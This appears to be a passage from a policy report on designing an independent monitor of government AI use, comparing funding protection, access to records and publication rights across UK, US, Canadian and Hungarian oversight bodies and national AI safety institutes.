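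In Japan, IPA receives an operating grant that it can spend flexibly within its approved plan. A minister therefore cannot cut the AI institute's share as a separate budget item, but IPA's head can spend that share on something else.

### Why $100 million might mean $10 million

The US Congress usually funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation permits spending on a programme, often up to a stated sum, and an appropriation provides the money. Different committees write the two, and even a large authorisation does not require Congress to appropriate any money.

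The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in the fiscal years 2027 to 2029, or $300 million in total, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million. The appropriations committees could lawfully repeat that figure each year, in which case CAISI would receive at most $30 million over the three years, a tenth of the authorised sum.

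The appropriations committees might well provide less than the authorised amount, because they work under an overall spending limit. The bill that funds CAISI also funds the FBI, NASA and the National Science Foundation, so an extra $90 million for CAISI would have to come from other programmes in the bill. Large gaps between authorised and appropriated amounts are common. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

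The words "up to $10 million" set a maximum but no minimum, so the Secretary of Commerce could comply by spending only $6 million on CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), a draft for fiscal 2027, does set a minimum for other work. It would require "not less than" $16.4 million of the department's trade money to go to enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese imports. The same wording for CAISI in an appropriations act would protect it better than a much larger authorisation.

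#### The committee vote of June 2026

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. When the House science committee advanced the Act, Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this sum "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

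According to Transformer, the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, and a procedural rule kept the bill from exceeding it. Transformer also says the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which does not quite match Roll Call's account. In either account, the members who knew most about CAISI's work could not decide its budget.

Few people openly opposed giving CAISI more funding. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But by early December Congress had not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The government was running on a stopgap law that was due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations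 Bills*. Such laws mostly keep spending at the previous year's rate.

Even an appropriation does not guarantee that the money will be spent. In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that most of the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it while litigation continued.

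### Three tests of budget protection

#### The UK National Audit Office

The National Audit Office gets its money through the Public Accounts Commission, a group of nine MPs. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee and the Leader of the House of Commons belong to it automatically. The Leader is the only minister allowed on the commission.

Each year the Comptroller and Auditor General and the audit office prepare an estimate of what the office needs. The commission reviews the estimate, may change it, and lays it before the Commons. It must consider the Treasury's advice but need not follow it. The Commons then votes on the money. The Comptroller and Auditor General's own salary comes directly from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, without a yearly vote.

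This stops departments from writing the budget of the office that audits them. If the Treasury wants a smaller audit office, it has to persuade a group made up almost entirely of backbenchers, and the Treasury's advice is only one consideration for them.

The arrangement has worked since the 1980s, but no government has seriously tried to deprive the office of funds in that time, so its record is weak evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attempt. A government with a large majority could vote the estimate down. Auditors also feel some pressure to set an example. When most departments faced cuts after 2010, the audit office offered savings of its own.

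#### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in 2008 to check the government's budget plans. Parliament elected its three members for single nine-year terms, and the council had its own office of analysts. The members had about as much formal job security as the head of any body in this comparison.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament. The country's Fiscal Council, under the economist György Kopits, criticised the new government's special taxes and its 2011 budget. At the end of the year, parliament removed nearly all of the council's money and abolished its office. It was replaced by a new council made up of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the president.

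The constitution that took effect in 2012 gave this new council a veto over the state budget. But the council had hardly any analysts of its own, so it depended on other institutions to assess whether a budget deserved a veto. A monitor of government AI power could similarly have strong legal powers but no staff to read the system logs.

Parliament cut the council's budget through ordinary legislation, so a rule that only stopped ministers from redirecting the money would not have helped. Requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to cut the budget below the previous year's level would have protected the council from most governments, but this one had the votes to make the cut anyway.

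#### The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to protect people from abusive lenders. It funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve to shield it from the banking lobby's influence over yearly budgets. The director asks for what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap. In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to two.

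The arrangement protected the bureau from the yearly vote, but its director could still turn down the money, and the President can dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 Trump removed the director and put his budget chief, Russell Vought, in charge. Vought told staff to stop almost all work and informed the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. The administration then tried to dismiss most of the staff, but lawsuits delayed it.

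In July 2025 Congress cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted for inflation. In November the administration argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money. The statute refers to the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the administration read this as profits, which the Federal Reserve did not then have. A federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, rejected the argument on 30 December. In January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

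The bureau's funding had stronger legal protection than any AI institute's, but it depended on Vought requesting it, and he wanted the bureau to do less. If the statute had required the Federal Reserve to transfer a fixed sum every quarter, he could still have refused to spend the money, but he could not have run down the bureau's account by not requesting transfers.

### Democratic control of spending

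Elected legislators control taxes and spending in a democracy, and every protected budget takes some of that control away. If a monitor has a guaranteed £20 million a year, a parliament that needs to save money has to cut other services instead, such as hospitals or schools. A body with a guaranteed income may also become wasteful, because nobody can threaten to cut its funds. Justice Samuel Alito made a version of the first objection in his 2024 dissent in the Consumer Bureau case, where he argued that Congress had given up its control over a powerful agency.

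Defenders of protected budgets reply that audits and legislative review can provide much of the missing control. The US Government Accountability Office audits the Consumer Bureau's accounts every year. In Britain, the Public Accounts Commission appoints an outside firm, which audits the National Audit Office and examines whether it gives value for money.

Auditing addresses the worry about waste better than the worry about priorities. An auditor can find that a monitor overpaid for computers, but cannot decide whether the country would gain more from the monitor or from a new clinic. That is a political choice, and legislators should keep making it. Under the British arrangement they do, because the Commons still votes on the budget. Ministers do not propose the amount, since they have a conflict of interest when the body reports on them. For a monitor, this seems a better model than income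 outside the yearly vote.

Multi-year settlements are also hard to set because the cost of studying AI is hard to predict. The science ministry's plan of October 2025 gave AISI just enough money to maintain its existing operations until 2030, but within a year the Treasury had increased the four-year total by half. The act governing a monitor could therefore treat the settlement as a minimum. The legislature could raise it at any time, but could lower it before the end of the period only after a separate vote and a published reason.

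### Support outside the budget

A testing body gets some of its most important resources in kind, from its host or another part of government, and the supplier can withdraw them without changing the body's budget.

Computing power is one example, because large evaluations need thousands of specialised chips and a government institute often runs them on a public supercomputer. The minister responsible for the supercomputer can give the institute's jobs a low priority. Transformer reports that some US legislators have considered moving CAISI to the Energy Department, partly because the department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The move would give CAISI better equipment, but CAISI would depend on the department for access to it.

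Companies can also supply resources in kind. The new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. That may be a good deal for a laboratory that looks for dangerous viruses, but a body that had to judge those two companies should not rely on them for so much of its resources. The monitor could face this problem too, since it would examine government systems built on those companies' models.

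Security clearances give the host a different kind of control. Staff need clearance to examine secret systems, and an official outside the institute usually grants it. As part of the July 2026 reorganisation, the Cabinet Office announced a new agency within its own group of organisations to run security vetting and the government's recruitment service. AISI's host will therefore also oversee the service that vets AISI's staff. A hostile department could delay a clearance for months and call the delay routine. American courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

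The government also controls exemptions from normal public-sector pay rules. AISI tops up the salaries of some technical staff with a special allowance, which ministers could withdraw. In the US, the AI Security and Innovation Act would limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it. Under that limit, a larger appropriation would not necessarily buy more expertise.

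The National Audit Office avoids much of this dependence because it employs its own staff outside the civil service and sets their pay. A monitor could have the same freedom. The act that creates it could also guarantee it a share of time on public supercomputers, set a deadline for decisions on security clearances, and let staff appeal a refusal to a judge. The monitor would still rely on others for computers and secret information, but a department that withheld them would be breaking a specific rule.

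## Powers to obtain information and the right to publish

None of the six AI institutes has a legal right to demand information from its own government about how that government uses AI. Without such a right, a monitor with a protected budget and a head with secure tenure could hire good investigators, but they would depend on ministries for access to records. The monitor would also need a right to publish, because otherwise ministers might be the only people to read its findings.

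### What the institutes may examine now

AISI, CAISI and the Japanese and Canadian institutes cannot compel anyone to give them information, but no law forbids them from examining government systems. A minister could ask AISI to test a system that a department uses to sort benefit claims, and the department would probably help. If it refused, AISI could only complain to the minister.

These institutes mainly serve government. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, for example, says it aims to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. Its website mentions no right to see other ministries' records.

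South Korea comes somewhat closer, because its science ministry can demand data under the AI Basic Act and, according to ITIF, the act's definition of an AI business operator includes government agencies. The ministry might therefore be able to demand data from another public body that provides an AI service. But the power belongs to the ministry, not the institute, and a minister would have to use it against colleagues.

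The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, is responsible for checking how EU institutions use AI.

Some governments also require departments to publish information about their own AI systems. Britain does this through policy, not statute. The Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records of algorithmic tools by January 2025, about a year after the policy became mandatory. People outside government could not tell how many tools had no published record.

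### Company models and government records

AISI can test a company's model to learn whether the model finds flaws in software or helps with a dangerous experiment. Testing does not show which ministries use the model, what they use it for, or who can change its instructions. That information would come from government records.

Suppose police in two countries use the same model to rank suspects. In one, officers review each ranking and often depart from it. In the other, they follow the ranking automatically, and the interior minister's advisers can change the criteria overnight. A test of the model would give the same result in both countries. To see the difference, a monitor would need the contract, the instructions officials gave the system, the list of people who can edit those instructions, and logs of how often officers overruled the rankings.

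The monitor would sometimes also need access to the working system, because logs cover only cases that have already come up. An investigator might want to submit invented cases that differ only in the suspect's political affiliation.

A department cannot avoid a legal demand by staying out of the country, as a foreign developer can, but it may not have kept the records. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, although the EU has delayed the rules for such systems. The act governing a monitor would need a similar duty, probably with a longer period, because an investigation may start years after a system is first used.

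### Three bodies that can demand government records

#### The UK National Audit Office

The Comptroller and Auditor General can examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources. Under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the auditor has a right of access to all documents reasonably required for this, and can demand explanations from the people who hold them. The National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General’s powers* (2016) explains that the auditor decides whether and when to carry out these examinations, and how many to do. The auditor must consider proposals from the Public Accounts Committee but does not have to follow them.

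The auditor has already used this freedom to examine AI. In March 2024 it published a survey of 87 government bodies, 37% of which said they had deployed AI. The survey shows that an existing watchdog can examine AI without a new act, though it relied on self-reported information.

The 1983 act has two limits that would matter for a monitor. First, the auditor may not question the merits of policy objectives. The auditor can report that an AI system for benefit claims cost twice as much as planned and made many mistakes, but cannot conclude that ministers were wrong to want one. A monitor could work under the same limit if its act stated that measuring a concentration of power does not count as questioning a policy. Otherwise a government could declare central control to be its objective and prevent the monitor from examining it.

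Secondly, in these examinations the right of access covers only documents held or controlled by the body under examination or by an authority it funds. Logs on an AI supplier's servers may fall outside this right unless the contract gives the department control of them. Parliament has dealt with a similar problem in financial audits, where the *Departmental accounts* provisions of another act let the auditor see documents that outsiders hold because they compile or handle a department's financial records. An act for the monitor could give it similar access to documents that AI suppliers hold.

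#### The UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the police, the intelligence agencies and other public authorities use surveillance powers such as intercepting messages and hacking into devices. The Commissioner's right to information is broader than the auditor's. Under Part 8 (*Oversight arrangements*) of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, anyone who holds or has held a position in a public authority must provide any documents, information and help the Commissioner requires, including access to equipment and systems.

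The Commissioner's powers are probably the best existing model for a monitor of government AI power, because they let an inspector use the system itself and question former officials. Public authorities must also report certain errors to the Commissioner without waiting for an inspection.

Under the act's provisions on the *Main functions of Commissioners*, the Commissioner reviews a list of surveillance powers and can review other intelligence work only if the Prime Minister directs it. In most of this work, the Commissioner must not jeopardise an operation or "unduly impede the operational effectiveness" of an intelligence service, a police force or a government department. This restriction is reasonable when an inspection could expose an undercover officer, but in a monitor's act, any busy department could use the same wording as an excuse to delay an inspection.

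An inspector with very broad access can still miss a problem. In 2019 MI5 told the Commissioner that it had kept surveillance data on computer systems without proper controls on copying and deletion, which people inside MI5 had known for years. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law between 2014 and 2019. The Commissioner could have demanded the relevant documents at any time after taking office in 2017, but did not know there was anything to ask for. A monitor would therefore need a complete list of the government's AI systems and a safe way for officials to report any missing from it.

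#### Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency

The Canadian agency reviews the country's two main intelligence services and any other department's work on national security. Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019) gives it a right to timely access to any information a department holds or controls, even if another act would restrict that access. Unlike the British auditor, it may also judge whether a department's use of its powers was reasonable and necessary.

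For reviews, the act settles two possible disputes in advance by expressly giving the agency access to lawyers' confidential advice and by letting it decide whether information is relevant. The act is less precise about investigations of complaints. There, the text published by Justice Canada overrides "any privilege under the law of evidence" but does not mention legal advice. One of the agency's members has had to argue that this wording covers legal advice to the federal police.

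A British dispute shows why it matters who decides what is relevant. In 2023 the Cabinet Office refused to give the official Covid inquiry Boris Johnson's complete WhatsApp messages and notebooks, arguing that some of the material was irrelevant. The Cabinet Office took the inquiry's chair to court and lost about five weeks later. A clear statutory power and a quick judgment worked well in this case, but they could not recover messages that officials had already deleted.

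The Canadian agency has no right to see Cabinet confidences, which include papers ministers use to reach decisions together. In a committee exchange recorded by openparliament.ca (2024), minister Dominic LeBlanc said that Parliament itself had protected these papers when it created the country's review bodies. He added that the Prime Minister had made an exception by authorising the disclosure of Cabinet documents.

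Ministers need some privacy to disagree with one another and change their minds. But Cabinet might well be where a decision is made to give the Prime Minister's office sole control of a powerful AI system, and that is the decision a monitor would most want to know about. The act establishing the monitor could keep the record of ministers' discussion confidential, but not the decision itself.

Someone independent should also check that a withheld paper is a Cabinet paper. Canada's Information Commissioner, who handles complaints about refused requests for government documents, currently cannot do this. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the commissioner said institutions only confirm that the Cabinet exclusion covers certain pages, and asked to be allowed to see those pages.

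### Four parts of a right to publish

A law can give a public body a right to publish in several separate ways:

1. A **power to publish** lets the body release its findings but does not require it to.
2. A **duty to publish by a date** makes a missing report easy to notice.
3. A **right to lay reports before the legislature** means that no minister has to deliver them. In Britain, it can also protect a report from libel claims, since the law covers papers that either House orders to be published.
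4. **Freedom from prior approval** means that nobody outside the body can delay or change the text.

| Body | What it may or must publish | Who puts reports before the legislature | Control before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office | May report the results of its value-for-money examinations, with no fixed date | The Comptroller and Auditor General | None |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | A yearly report, with no fixed date; other reports only if the Prime Minister asks for publication | The Prime Minister | The Prime Minister may cut passages after consulting the Commissioner |
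| Canadian review agency | A yearly report, and special reports in the public interest | The Prime Minister or another minister, within 15 sitting days | The agency must consult departments about secrets |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | A yearly report, and others when it chooses | The committee | The Prime Minister may cut passages after consulting the committee |

The audit office's direct route to the Commons is useful when a minister misrepresents a report. In July 2018 Esther McVey, the minister in charge of benefits, told MPs that the auditors wanted a new benefit introduced faster, but they had recommended in their report that the programme pause before taking on more claimants. The Comptroller and Auditor General, Amyas Morse, corrected her in an open letter, and she apologised to the Commons.

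The Commissioner's position is weaker. The act requires the yearly report "as soon as reasonably practicable" after the end of the year, and the Commissioner's office sent its report for 2017 to the Prime Minister in December 2018 (IPCO, 2018). A monitor that took as long might describe AI systems that ministries had already replaced. Still, prime ministers have not used their control to remove the substance of the reports. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) found that the reports reveal a significant amount about how surveillance powers work.

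### Who decides what to cut

Under the *Oversight arrangements* of the 2016 act, the Prime Minister may withhold from publication any part of the Commissioner's annual report that would harm national security, the prevention of serious crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the bodies under review. The Prime Minister may also withhold anything whose publication would be "contrary to the public interest", and could probably use that last ground to hide an embarrassing finding about AI.

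In Canada, the review agency writes its own text but must consult the heads of the departments concerned to make sure that it does not reveal secrets or legal advice. This gives the agency more of the decision, but a department can still exaggerate the danger of publishing, and the agency may find it hard to prove otherwise.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee voted in April 2014 to release a summary of its report on the CIA's treatment of suspected terrorists, and the White House let the CIA lead the redactions. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, rejected the first redacted version because it removed facts that supported the findings, and the two sides negotiated until December. Feinstein could hold out because she had a committee's support and a public platform, but the head of a small monitoring body might have given in.

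A judge could settle disputes over what to cut from a monitor's report. Courts already handle secret evidence. In a case about a complaint against Canada's intelligence service, Justice Heckman of the Federal Court of Appeal held that a court can let the judge hearing a case see the uncensored record while withholding it from the person who brought the case. A judge who can read a monitor's full report can also check whether a proposed cut protects secret information or is only meant to protect a minister.

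Marking omissions limits abuse and has few drawbacks, though it reveals nothing about a report that is never published. If a report shows where each cut is, a journalist or legislator can ask about it, and a government that cuts half a chapter will look as though it has something to hide. The British rule for the Commissioner's report is weak because the Prime Minister only has to state whether any part is missing. A better rule would require the government to mark each cut where it occurs and give its length and legal ground.

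### Three tests of publication

#### The Russia report

The Intelligence and Security Committee consists of members of both Houses of Parliament who may see secret material. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, the committee gave its annual report to the Prime Minister, who laid it before Parliament. A 2013 act let the committee report directly to Parliament, but it must still send each report to the Prime Minister first, and the act sets no deadline for a response.

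On 17 October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian activity in Britain, after the intelligence agencies had agreed the redactions. Its chair, Dominic Grieve, said prime ministers normally answered within ten days. Johnson had not answered when Parliament dissolved for an election on 6 November. His office said he needed time to consider the report properly. He cleared it for publication on 13 December, the day after he won the election.

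By then the committee no longer existed, because it lapses at the end of each Parliament. The government took until July 2020 to set up a new one, which published the report on 21 July, within days of its first meeting. The report criticised successive governments for failing to investigate whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU.

The rule on marking cuts worked, since readers could see where material was missing, but it did not affect when the report was published. A ten-day limit for the Prime Minister would have let the committee publish before the election, and a monitor with permanent staff could have released a cleared report without waiting for new members.

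#### The unpublished NIST study

In August 2025 Wired reported that NIST had finished a study of AI safety but never published it. The study covered a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Teams spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. According to Wired's anonymous sources, NIST held back this study and several others on AI because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

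If the sources are right, NIST had the power to publish the study, and its managers withheld it without being ordered to. A right to publish without prior approval would therefore not have helped. A legal duty to publish by a fixed date would have helped, because the managers would have had to explain the missing report or break the law.

#### AISI's letter of November 2026

AISI's warning to Burnham, a letter from de Zoete and Burnikell dated 29 November, became public the next day. According to the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that day that he would release the letter in the afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office did so, and AISI also posted it on its own website that day. Because Burnham wanted the letter published, its release does not show whether AISI could have posted it against his wishes.

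### What the six institutes publish

No statute gives any of the six a right to publish its test results without approval.

| Institute | Legal position | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | No right of its own; ministers could stop a report | Reports on AI trends and selected tests of models |
| CAISI | No right of its own; the Secretary of Commerce could stop a report | Evaluations of some American and Chinese models |
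| Japanese institute | The AI Promotion Act is silent; the institute depends on its host, IPA | Mostly guides to testing |
| Canadian institute | No right for the ministry's office; CIFAR's university researchers can normally publish | Guidance, and research through its partners |
| Korean institute | Article 12 does not provide for publication of findings | ITIF has proposed that the institute publish tests of systems already in use |
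| EU AI Office | The Commission decides, subject to duties to protect trade secrets | Guidelines for companies; little enforcement record so far |

AISI publishes quite a lot, although it has no duty to. Rost finds that its evaluation reports and free testing software make it more transparent than any voluntary scheme that companies run. But AISI chooses what to release, and in February 2024 it said it would publish only selected results and keep its methods confidential, partly to prevent manipulation of the tests. Outsiders can request more information under the Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

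Agreements with companies further limit what the institutes can choose to publish. CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 but did not release the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies may ask it to withhold. CAISI has more freedom with models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a harsh evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing an agreement. The result also suited the administration, which wanted to show that American AI was better. The US and UK institutes had jointly published tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, so they do not report only on foreign rivals.

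Companies can also restrict what other testers publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of the redactions may have protected legitimate trade secrets, but Anthropic still helped decide what the public could read.

In July 2026 the Canadian institute published advice on what evaluators should share, arguing that clear and consistent reporting helps people understand and trust the results. No law requires any of the six to follow such advice.

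### Secrets and cooperation

Publication can do harm. Smugglers could learn from a detailed report on an AI system that screens travellers how to avoid it, and a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone build a weapon. Officials and companies may also stop cooperating if everything they reveal can be made public, and a body serves the public poorly if publishing one damaging report cuts off its information for years.

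Existing oversight bodies offer several remedies for the first problem, including a classified annex. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner puts techniques and operational details in a confidential annex to the yearly report, so the public part can appear without a long argument over every sentence. However, that annex goes to the Prime Minister, who might be the subject of a monitor's most sensitive findings, so a monitor's annex should also go to somebody outside the government.

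Delayed publication suits flaws that a department can repair. Security researchers who find a weakness in software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. A monitor that finds a flaw in a police system could do the same. The publication date has to be set in advance, because otherwise the department could keep asking for more time.

A legislative committee with security clearance can receive information withheld from the public, so it can compare the full report with the published version and object if too much was cut. But its members may be unable to use what they learn. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about a secret surveillance programme that he was not allowed to discuss with his staff or with experts. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it. A newspaper revealed the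 programme to the public more than two years later.

Governments can also weaken a committee that receives a monitor's secret findings through its membership and staff. In Britain, the Prime Minister nominates the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, and in May 2025 the committee complained that its staff were controlled by the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees. Such a committee should have its own technical advisers with security clearance, and most of its members should come from outside the governing party.

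Losing companies' cooperation is a more serious risk for AISI, which relies on their goodwill, than for a monitor. AISI could reduce this risk by agreeing the terms of publication with the company before each test. The company might get two weeks to correct factual errors and point out trade secrets, but no veto over the conclusions. AISI could also publish the names of companies that refuse access, although Rost notes that no rule currently requires this. Publishing names might annoy some companies, but others would not want to be named.

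A monitor could still demand records after publishing a damaging report, but officials might stop explaining informally what the records mean, and they might write less down. To keep officials talking, the monitor's founding statute could protect the identity of those who speak in confidence, while the monitor bases its published findings on documents and tests that others can check.
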